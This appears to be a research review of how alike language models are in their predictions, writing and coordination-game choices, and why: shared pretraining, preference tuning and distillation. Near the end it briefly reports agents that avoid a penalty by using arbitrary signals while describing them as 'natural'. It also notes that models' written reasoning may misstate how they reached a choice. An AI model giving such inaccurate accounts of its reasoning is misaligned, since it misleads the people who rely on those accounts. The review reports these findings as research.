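*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, by Gorecki and Hardt (2025), tests two opposite worries on the same models. One is that all models reject the same people, leaving them no alternative. The other is that equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's outcome depends on which model handles the case. Gorecki and Hardt gave 50 models six prediction tasks under four variations of the prompt. The models included leading commercial ones and open ones with 1 billion to 141 billion parameters.

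The project's code, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, illustrates the method with census records. The prompt describes a person by age, schooling, occupation, working hours and other facts, and the model predicts whether the person has a high income. The code can change the layout, order and level of detail of these facts, and the word that links each fact to its value. The comparison includes only models whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the best, so that weak models' errors aren't mistaken for variety.

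Neither worry was fully justified. The models were clearly similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also produced some diversity in a single model's predictions.

The income prediction result looks more reassuring than the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which many applicants got no interviews. Part of the difference probably comes from the simulation's limit on how many applicants each firm could interview, so even slight agreement about the weakest applicants could shut them out everywhere. Income prediction has no such limit. How often models all reject the same case depends on the decision rule as well as on the models.

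The result on prompts suggests that a tester could easily vary partners by changing the prompt, without adding a developer. But if a partner behaves differently only because the prompt gives the same facts in a different order, the variation is closer to noise than to a second disposition.

### Similar ideas in open-ended answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different companies answer differently when a request has no right answer. They used 100 requests from real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They ran more than 70 models and gave detailed results for 25. Each model answered every request 50 times, at a temperature high enough to allow plenty of variation.

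Jiang and colleagues compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then calculated the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones. For 79 percent of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so changing the model often changed the answer little more than asking the same model again.

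Some of the overlap was word for word. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of a slim iPhone case, both DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". For each request, the researchers picked out the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models. These came from about eight different models on average, whereas they would all come from one if every model had its own style.

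Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers need a better point of comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

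An effect remains after this correction. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Models therefore give very similar answers two to three times as often as the shared request alone would explain. The count of eight models is harder to interpret. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 random answers would come from about 22 models. The lower count suggests that models still have recognizable styles.

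The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed two main groups, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues took answers from 43 of the original models and labeled what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 90 percent of these answers and weaving in only 3 percent, with a long tail of rare alternatives, so the answers were even more concentrated than the two groups suggest. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried with newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

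Rewording the request made those newer models' answers more varied. One version told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Measured by the number of independent directions in which answers vary, variety within each model rose 66 percent, but variety among the 15 models' average answers rose only 26 percent. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. Better prompts may therefore do much more to reduce repetition within each model than to make models differ from one another.

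Models from the same company can also differ from one another. *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs* (Hao, 2026) collected replies from four OpenAI models, which each replied 100 times to 61 messages from real chats between people solving science problems together. Replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.44 to 0.60 for replies from two different models. The second range is lower than the one Jiang and colleagues found between companies, but Hao used a different embedding model and different texts, so the two studies can't show whether OpenAI's models resemble one another less than they resemble other companies' models.

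### Comparisons with people

Whether models are too alike also depends on how varied people are. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they did not use the answers as a baseline.

Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on standard creativity tests. They found that models' answers resembled other models' answers much more than people's answers resembled one another, as Kim and colleagues report. Similar results have come from a test that asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible. More than 90 percent of models' lists in one experiment included "ocean", according to Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*

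*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* reports the same gap in values, with the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varying substantially more than the responses of 21 leading models. The smaller variation among models matters when researchers use them in place of human participants. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), which compares agreement among models with agreement among human readers, warns that "a population simulated from several models is not several populations."

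These comparisons with people are stronger evidence of a shared component than similarity scores alone, because people face the same question and the same obvious answers. However, they don't fully isolate the developer's role, because people in a group differ in age, culture and experience, while most of these models play the same role of helpful assistant.

### Are models growing more alike?

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether models are becoming more alike, though their designs differ in several ways. Patel and colleagues found that answers from different companies' models have grown more alike over three years. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that each model's own answers have become more alike, but that different models have not become more like one another.

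| | Patel and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | 68 open and closed models from 12 developers | 15 small open models from five families |
| **Release dates** | March 2023 to July 2026 | 2024 to 2026 |
| **Prompts** | 10 creativity tasks and 100 user requests | 279 user requests |
| **Answers per model and prompt** | 1 | 30 |
| **Measures** | Embedding distance | Embedding distance and 24 others |

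Patel and colleagues sorted the models into nine groups by release date. Within each group, they measured the distance between answers from different companies' models, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. On the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for original uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On user requests from the set used by Jiang and colleagues, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that the result didn't depend on a few models, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one random model from each company in each group, and the trend was downward every time.

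Qiu and colleagues followed the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite families, with one model from each family per year. Besides embeddings, they measured features such as shared phrases, vocabulary, length, formatting and how answers open and close. Between-model distance changed significantly on 21 of the 25 measures and rose on 14 of them. Within-model distance changed significantly on 22 and fell on 17.

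The two studies found changes in the same direction on embedding distance, the only type of measure both used. Qiu and colleagues found that this distance fell by 10 percent between models. The apparent contradiction therefore comes mostly from their other measures. One of these matches answers sentence by sentence instead of reducing each answer to a single list of numbers, and it showed a 9.6 percent rise in the distance between models. Newer models seem to choose more similar themes but differ more in the specific points they make.

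The sentence-level measure probably deserves more weight than whole-answer embeddings. Qiu and colleagues had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.61 with the sentence-level measure and 0.42 with whole-answer embeddings. In one pair, the embedding similarity was 0.85, but people rated the answers' overall similarity only 2 out of 5.

But the count of 14 rising measures out of 21 overstates how much models have diverged, because it weights every measure equally. Differences in how answers end grew the most, by 169 percent, while distances based on shared phrases rose by only 1 to 3 percent. Models also became more alike in their use of lists and paragraphs, which people notice more. If the partners in a pool make the same offers, differences in how they sign off add little to it.

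Repetition within models can also make different models appear to converge. The average embedding distance between two models' answers equals the average distance between answers from the same model plus a gap between the two models' average answers. Qiu and colleagues also measured 18 current models and found an embedding distance of 0.176 between models and 0.101 within them. The gap is therefore 0.075, and more than half of the distance between models is variation that each model shows when it answers the same request twice.

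If the within-model distance falls from 0.12 to 0.10 while the gap stays at 0.07, the between-model distance drops from 0.19 to 0.17, more than a tenth, although the models' average answers are no closer than before. Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per request, so they could not tell whether models were repeating themselves more or their average answers were converging. Qiu and colleagues found that newer models repeat themselves more on most measures, so some of the decline that Patel and colleagues saw may come from repetition.

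The prompts affect the size of the trend. The fall on the Alternate Uses Task was about eight times as steep as on the user requests, and Qiu and colleagues used no comparable task. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text. If newer models write longer lists that all include the common uses, the lists could become more alike even if each contains more unusual ideas.

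It is less clear how much the choice of models matters. Qiu and colleagues' trend analysis left out the large commercial models, which testers most often choose as partners. Nobody has yet applied the finer measures to successive generations of these models, so it is unknown whether they have diverged in the same way.

### From similar answers to similar moves

Partner models can write almost the same thing and then act differently. Two models might explain in nearly identical words why trust matters in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but then one cooperates and the other defects because it is the final round. Their messages would have very similar embeddings, but the tested agent would face opposite moves. Conversely, two models might write in completely different styles and both defect.

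Benchmarks also usually pose each question separately, without an opponent who reacts to what has already happened, as in a repeated game. The messages in Hao's experiment came from ongoing conversations, so Hao could compare a model's replies with and without the earlier messages. The typical similarity between the two was only 0.40 to 0.45, compared with about 0.75 between replies that one model gave under the same conditions. If context changes a reply that much, two models that answer isolated questions alike could still react differently to a betrayal during a repeated game.

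Models from the same company make slightly more similar benchmark errors than other pairs do, but this similarity doesn't always extend to games. In Affonso's experiments, OpenAI's models differed widely in how often they cooperated, which a tester would have had little reason to expect from their benchmark errors.

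## Where the similarity comes from: training data, post-training and copying

A tester's options for dealing with similar partner models depend on why the models are similar. If models behave alike because every developer trains on much the same text, another company's model will probably behave that way too. If post-training is the cause, the tester could tune an open model differently. If one company trained its model on another's output, the tester can drop one of the two and lose little. Any of these causes could make finished models resemble each other in the same way, so the most useful evidence comes from studies that vary one cause and hold the others fixed.

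### Overlapping pretraining text

The cleanest way to test the effect of shared text would be to train some models on the same text and others on separate text, then compare how similar they are. Bommasani and colleagues did this with small classifiers and found that training them on the same records generally made them fail the same people more often. Large language models are far more expensive to train, so researchers studying their similarity often look inside finished models instead.

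A model turns each input into a long list of numbers called a representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns only from text and another only from images. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things.

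Two models can hold the same information in different coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compared how models arrange inputs relative to one another. They used captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten others whose captions a language model places nearest to its caption, and the ten others whose images a vision model places nearest to its image. The score is the average share of neighbors that appear on both lists, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

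"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes several reasons why different models develop similar representations. The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best of these, and neural networks tend to favor simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. None of these reasons depends on shared training data. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained on entirely separate data would still arrive at a similar representation, and using models from several developers would add even less variety than the overlap in their data suggests.

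The evidence in the original paper was mixed. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more alike. The similarity score between language and vision models was higher for more capable language models but reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even this score overstated the agreement. The original test used only 1,024 image-caption pairs, so two models could pick the same neighbor because nothing closer was available. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the search covered 15 million pairs. The rise in agreement with ability also leveled off, as recent language models with better reasoning scores matched the vision model less closely than the earlier trend predicted.

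For a pool of language models, the more important result comes from comparing language models with each other. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families descriptions of images and compared how the models ordered the distances between images of the same kind of object. The orderings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The challenge therefore applies to the match between text and images, and language models still appear to organize text in very similar ways. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also narrows the original claim. According to Koepke and colleagues, it found that correcting for network size largely removed the evidence of overall convergence but left the agreement about near neighbors.

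These results don't isolate the effect of shared pretraining text. The six models might organize descriptions similarly because their training data included the same websites, or because training on any large sample of English would produce the same relationships.

### Why similar representations can lead to different choices

A representation determines which situations a model treats as similar, but not what the model does in them. Suppose two models represent every moment of a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same two numbers, one for how badly the partner has just behaved and one for how likely another round is. Model A cooperates whenever the second number is larger than the first, while Model B cooperates only if the first number is zero. After a defection that both represent as (0.5, 0.8), A cooperates and B defects, so an agent tested against them would meet two different response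 profiles despite their identical representations.

Koepke and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies in which models behaved alike although their internal representations did not match. A tester therefore can't use internal similarity as a substitute for observing how the models behave.

### Before and after post-training

The effect of post-training is easier to isolate, because researchers can compare a pretrained model with its tuned versions. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, made this comparison with Meta's Llama 2, now several generations old. They had models write up to ten reviews of each of 742 books and compared them with ten human reviews per book from Goodreads. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative. The table gives the share of books whose reviews were almost all positive, meaning an average above 0.95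 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reviewer | Books with almost only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, pretrained only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 fine-tuned on example conversations) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (Meta's version, also trained on human preferences) | 82.1% |

All three models started from the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain the gap between 5.9 and 82.1 percent. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 went further, writing almost only positive reviews for every book when given the same instruction. This is what one would expect if both companies rewarded an upbeat tone, but Wu and colleagues had no pretrained versions of OpenAI's models to compare.

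They conclude that preference training reduces variety the most. The comparison between Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat is weaker evidence for this, because the two models also learned from different example answers. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so some of its cheerfulness may come from ChatGPT.

Making each model less varied doesn't necessarily make different companies' models more alike. Suppose two pretrained models each cooperate at random half the time, so they make the same choice 50 percent of the time. If both companies' tuning raises cooperation to 95 percent, the agreement rate rises to 90.5 percent (0.95² + 0.05²). If one company's tuning raises it to 95 percent and the other's lowers it to 5 percent, the agreement rate drops to 9.5 percent (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). Each model becomes equally predictable in both cases, so a study of one model's variety can't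 show whether tuning made the companies' models more or less alike.

Qiu and colleagues followed two openly published models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through the same stages of post-training. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, and the second was direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The final stage was reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. After each stage, both models answered the same 263 open-ended requests.

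The embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning, so preference training accounts for about nine tenths of the drop. The answers also became more alike in sentence-level content and wording.

The form of the answers changed less uniformly. Many of the two models' distinctive conventions became pronounced during fine-tuning. In later training, the models kept diverging through the final stage in how they opened and closed answers and whether they used headers, but they became more alike in how heavily they used lists. The gap in the range of their vocabulary grew during preference training and then narrowed. The same process can therefore make two models say more similar things while their styles diverge in some ways.

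Two models are a small sample, and the Allen Institute for AI post-trained both, although Tülu 3 started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1. Their content may have converged because one institute used similar methods and data, so the result can't show whether preference training by rival companies would have the same effect. Some of the fall in distance may also come from each model repeating itself more, as in the comparison of model generations.

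Other research suggests that the outcome depends on how a model is trained. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues, in which variety collapsed at different stages depending on the training data and the order of training. They also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that a drop in overall variety need not mean less variety among the good answers. A tester using a partner pool therefore loses little if tuning removes only incoherent moves.

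All these experiments measured writing. Affonso conjectures that tuning also drives models' differences in cooperation, but testing that would require the same models to play the same games before and after each stage of tuning.

### Training on another developer's output

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers from a "teacher" model. Training makes the student more likely to use the teacher's words when it gets a similar request, so it picks up the teacher's habits along with its skills. When the teacher belongs to another company, the student becomes a partial copy of that company's model.

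A student model may copy its teacher more on some kinds of task than on others. Suppose the student copies its teacher in 30 percent of situations, and in the rest the two choose independently and agree half the time. They then agree 65 percent of the time overall (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). But if the copied 30 percent is all programming tasks, the two may still agree only half the time in negotiations. Their similarity on a given task therefore depends on which tasks the teacher's answers cover as well as on how many answers there are.

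Some cases are well documented. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In an April 2025 paper, researchers at Alibaba described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for small versions of its Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper more relevant to partner pools, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents to help train a smaller model for that task.

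American companies also train their models on text from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently but began fine-tuning it on text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Inkling could therefore share habits with Kimi despite its separate pretraining.

### Allegations of large-scale copying

The largest claims of copying are allegations by companies that say other developers trained on their models' outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It used IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies to attribute the traffic to the three developers. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence.

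Anthropic listed reasoning, programming and the use of software tools as the main targets, none of which is a strategic disposition. But it also alleged that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. A model trained this way would learn to produce answers that Claude grades highly, without copying Claude's sentences. If Claude gave higher grades to conciliatory answers, for example, the model could become more conciliatory.

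The accusations grew over the year. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, and Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless and said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

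In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on OpenAI's output, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

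Even accurate counts of exchanges don't show how many answers a company used in training or how much those answers changed the finished model. AsiaOne quotes a US official who says Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

### Measurements of copying

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of copying by comparing models' answers with GPT-4o's on general questions, math problems and user conversations. Another language model rated the similarity of style, logic and content from 1 to 5. An earlier release of GPT-4o scored 4.24, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max came close at 4.17. The scores were 4.10 for DeepSeek-V3, 3.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.63 for Llama 3.1.

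Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data to check that the score responds to copying. On one set of questions, the model's similarity score was 3.55 after one pass through the data and 4.22 after three. The score therefore detects copying, but a high score doesn't prove it, since models from two companies that reward the same kind of answer could also score high.

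Their other test provides more specific evidence. They questioned each model persistently about its identity and counted how often it wrongly claimed to be another company's model. Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 each did so in about 25 percent of attempts, while Claude almost never did. Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude, which fits the idea that it had learned from Claude's answers.

Pretrained models misidentified themselves more often than their tuned versions. The pretrained Qwen2.5-72B did so 21 percent of the time and the tuned version never did, yet the tuned version still scored 4.14 for similarity to GPT-4o. Post-training can evidently teach a model its own name without removing other similarities, so correct answers about identity are poor evidence of independence. Wrong answers don't prove deliberate distillation either. The pretrained Llama 3.1-70B had the highest error rate, 29 percent,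 but its tuned version was the least similar to GPT-4o. Ordinary web text that quotes chatbots could have caused its mistakes.

These measurements cover models from early 2025 or earlier, and neither test involved strategic choices. They support treating some pairs of developers as related, but a tester can't convert a similarity score of 4.17 into a correlation between moves in a game.

### What remains untested in closed models

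Researchers can't separate these causes in the commercial models they test most often. To measure the effect of shared pretraining text, they would need to know what text each company trained its model on, but Wu and colleagues describe most training data as "a closely guarded secret". To isolate the effect of post-training, they would need the pretrained versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the examples and rewards used to shape the finished models, and the companies don't publish these.

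Copying among the leading American companies is especially hard to assess. Most public accusations are about Chinese companies copying American models, so they offer little evidence about whether OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models have learned from one another. Each of the three companies could also have unintentionally trained its models on the others' answers by collecting text from the web.

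Researchers could use an open model to test whether copying can transfer a strategic disposition. They would fine-tune one copy of the pretrained model on negotiation transcripts from another company's model and a second copy on human transcripts, then have both copies play the same games. The results would not show how much copying took place in any closed model.

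## Coordination experiments: do different models pick the same answer?

Testers can't predict how alike two models' choices will be from similar training or writing alone, so they also need experiments in which the models' choices affect each other. Coordination games are the simplest of these. Ballestero and colleagues gave the same coordination games to copies of one model, pairs of different models, and people. Testers can use the results to estimate how much similarity remains when a different model replaces a copy.

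### Picking, matching and differing

The experiment used 12 open questions, such as ones asking for a city, a color, a disease or a month. Each question came in three versions. In the picking version, players only had to give a valid answer. In the matching version, they earned a reward only if they gave the same answer as another player. In the differing version, they earned a reward only if they gave a different answer from the other player.

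Sixteen models answered each version of every question 50 times, for a total of 28,800 answers. The models included Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and smaller open models. Ballestero and colleagues also recruited 301 people in the United States, about 100 for each version. Participants earned $1 for taking part and could win another $1 through their answers. The models' prompt described a reward, but they received no payment.

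The main measure is the agreement rate, the probability that two independently sampled answers are the same. Each possible answer contributes the product of the two players' probabilities of giving it, and the agreement rate is the sum of these products. Suppose model A answers Paris 60 percent of the time and Tokyo 40 percent, while model B answers Paris 50 percent of the time and London 50 percent. Paris is the only answer they share, so they agree 30 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.5).

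A higher agreement rate raises the players' average score in the matching game and lowers it in the differing game. If each player gets 1 point for a successful round and 0 for a failed one, A and B average 0.30 points each in the matching game and 0.70 in the differing game.

Two copies of A agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and two copies of B agree 50 percent of the time, while A and B agree with each other 30 percent of the time. Two different models can never agree more often than the average of the rates at which copies of each agree, because p² + q² is never less than 2pq, where p and q are the two models' probabilities of giving a particular answer. Replacing copies with different models therefore can't raise average agreement, and the experiment measures how far it falls.

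### What changing the model buys

| Players | Picking | Matching | Differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Pairs of models picked the same answer more often than pairs of people did in all three versions, even when the two models were different. The models therefore did better than people when the goal was to match and worse when the goal was to differ.

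Ballestero and colleagues don't calculate how much of the gap between models and people disappears when a different model replaces a copy, but the averages allow a rough estimate. In the picking version, copies agreed 44 percentage points more often than people, and using different models removed 21 of those points, or 48 percent of the gap. It removed 46 percent in the matching version (19 of 41 points) and 78 percent in the differing version (18 of 23 points).

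Two people may be the wrong comparison for two copies of a model, though, because the copies are closer to one person answering the same question twice, who might well repeat the answer. A fairer comparison is between two different models and two different people. The models still agreed roughly two to three times as often as the people in the picking and differing versions, and 1.7 times as often in the matching version.

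Of the 120 possible pairs of different models, 13 share a developer, and six of those are pairs of DeepSeek models. This has little effect on the averages. Even if the 13 pairs agreed as often as copies do, the other 107 would still agree about 34, 51 and 7 percent of the time in the three versions. But some of those 107 pairs share a pretrained model, because DeepSeek made three of its four models by further training versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

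Ballestero and colleagues chart the agreement rate for every pair of models but don't compare pairs from the same developer with pairs from different developers. Their averages therefore show the benefit of using a different model, but not how much of that benefit requires a model from a different developer.

In a smaller experiment, *Can LLMs Coordinate?* gave 75 short prompts to five models, each from a different company: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. The scores imply that an average pair matched on 43 percent of the prompts. All five chose 7 as a number between 1 and 10, and all five answered "a minor lake" with "pond", which is not an obvious reply.

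The 43 percent is lower than the 53 percent in the larger experiment, but some of the prompts were harder, such as "a surprising word", and the answers had to match exactly. Each model also answered only once, so the experiment didn't measure how often a model would match a copy of itself. The results do show that models from five different companies can often agree.

Other experiments suggest that closely related models agree more. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), Hayler and colleagues found that leading models coordinated well with their own copies but poorly with other models. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues found in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) that groups from a single family (Llama, Qwen or GPT-OSS) coordinated better than a mixture of all three.

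The comparison by Aharon and colleagues probably exaggerates the effect of model family. They pooled the answers from all models in a group before measuring agreement, so some comparisons were between two answers from the same model. If each model is equally represented, these make up about half of all comparisons in a group of two models but only about a seventh in a group of seven. The smaller family groups would therefore score higher even if two models from the same family were no more alike than two from different families.

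### Habit and strategy

Two models can give the same answer because it is their usual one or because each expects the other to choose it. Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity that appears without any incentive "primary algorithmic monoculture", and they measure it with the picking version. They use "strategic algorithmic monoculture" for similarity that agents adjust when they are rewarded or penalized for agreeing.

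The distinction builds on the idea of a focal point, which the economist Thomas Schelling introduced to explain how people coordinate without talking. A focal point is an option that stands out enough for each player to expect the other to choose it. Two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower, even if neither would otherwise have gone there.

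Some of the models' answers changed in this way, so the models were evidently doing more than repeating their favorite answers. The number 1 made up 6 percent of their answers in the picking version but 79 percent in the matching version, and the letter E rose from 8 to 50 percent.

Not all the models responded to the incentives, though. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 92 percent of the time both when picking and when matching, and 93 percent when they were supposed to differ. Without Gemma, the average agreement between copies in the differing version would fall from 27 to 23 percent. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed less often when matching (79 percent) than when picking (89 percent). DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini were much better at differing, with agreement rates of 11 to 14 percent.

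Some of the change from picking to matching may come from extra thinking rather than incentives, because both game prompts included an instruction to think thoroughly before answering and the picking prompt didn't. Comparing matching with differing isolates the effect of incentives better, since those two prompts differed only in which result earned the reward. Copies agreed 72 percent of the time when rewarded for matching and 27 percent when rewarded for differing, so the models clearly responded to incentives on average.

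The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Ballestero and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort each piece of reasoning into one of eight categories without showing it which version of the question the model had been asked. In the picking version, most models gave no strategy or went with the first obvious answer. When trying to match, they mostly considered what would occur to the other player or what would stand out as a meeting point. When trying to differ, they mostly looked for something obscure.

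The models' reasoning changed more than their behavior. Strategies suited to the game became 68 percentage points more common in both versions, while agreement between copies rose by 14 points when the goal was to match and fell by 31 when it was to differ. A model can reason correctly that it should pick something obscure and still fail, because its partner reasons the same way and reaches the same obscure answer. In the differing version, the letter Q made up a third of the models' letter answers, and Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar together made up a third of the city answers. Written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of how a model reached its answer, so the choices are stronger evidence.

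Pairs of models that agreed more often in the picking version also tended to agree more often in both games, so habits still mattered when the incentives changed. A tester could therefore use simple picking questions as a quick first check for pairs that are likely to give the same answer, at least on tasks of this kind.

### Making copies differ

Two copies of a model given the same prompt choose from the same probabilities, which limits how often they can give different answers. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in one round with K options, the copies can differ at most 1 − 1/K of the time, and they reach that limit only by choosing every option with equal probability. With 12 months to choose from, they will agree at least 8 percent of the time. Two different models face no such limit, because one can always say March and the other always May.

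Most models in the main experiment were far from the limit, so Ballestero and colleagues tried to get more varied answers from them. They first had each model list 100 valid answers, or all of them for letters and months, and then pick one at random. Agreement fell from 27 to 12 percent between copies of the same model and from 9 to 4 percent between different models, about the same as the human rate. The models could therefore list many alternatives but didn't make full use of them in the game. Even with the lists, their picks weren't truly random, since the agreement rate would have been only about 2 percent if every model had picked evenly from the same list.

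Changing the temperature helped less. Copies agreed more often at the lowest settings in all three versions. They agreed less often at the highest settings, but the drop was too small to rule out chance. At every temperature, models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

Ballestero and colleagues also gave the models personas with the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of the human participants. This brought copies of the same model somewhat closer to human behavior, but they were still much worse than people at choosing different answers. When different models played together, the personas didn't help them choose different answers and made them worse at choosing the same one. Testers who add personas to a mix of models may therefore get less variety than the persona descriptions suggest.

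Roles can work better if the agents are also told how to use them. Yuan and colleagues labeled two copies of a Qwen model Leader and Follower and had them collect colored balls. In the competitive version, a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it, and with the labels alone the pair never finished the task at temperature 0. The researchers then told each copy to work out whether the task called for splitting up or acting together, and to use its label to find its own part. This succeeded 99.6 percent of the time across competitive, cooperative and mixed tasks, compared with 71.1 percent when each copy tried to predict the other's move.

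The two copies choose different balls because they follow the same plan. This is a useful way to divide work, but it adds little variety to a pool of partners, and the copies might still react identically to a betrayal.

### What players know about each other

Knowing that the other player is a copy should make coordination easier, since a model could predict its partner by considering what it would do itself. Ballestero and colleagues tested this by telling models that the other player was a person using an identical copy of them. On average, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matching game and fell by 2.0 in the differing game, and neither change was statistically significant. Models without step-by-step reasoning, however, became significantly better at differing. Telling models that they faced "another person" also made little difference.

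In one signaling game, agents coordinated less well when they knew they were identical copies. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that could either accept a penalty to reveal information to a partner or use a signal with no agreed meaning. To avoid the penalty, the agents adopted arbitrary signals and described them as the "natural" choice. Their worse performance suggests that copies of a model don't consistently treat the same signal as natural. Models that agree on a popular city may still disagree on what a new signal means, even when they are copies.

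Newer models have done well in some games against copies of themselves. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that it was playing against a copy of itself. The researchers scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When the players had to choose different actions, several small open models scored below −0.5, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also did well.

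The two commercial models probably got these high scores by using some difference between the players, such as their positions as Players 1 and 2. Copies that choose from the same probabilities can do little better than random play, which scores about 0 in a game that rewards differing. The scores therefore don't necessarily mean that newer models are better at choosing unpredictably. The questions about cities and colors gave players no such difference to use.

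Information about similarity can also affect cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar they were to the other player in games where both could benefit from cooperating. Higher similarity usually led to more cooperation, but the size of the effect varied drastically between models. Cooperation fell when the prompt described the same measure in terms of differences between the players. Naming the partner's model in the prompt may therefore change the behavior being tested, so testers should give every partner in the pool the same kind of information.

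### Focal points that people and models don't share

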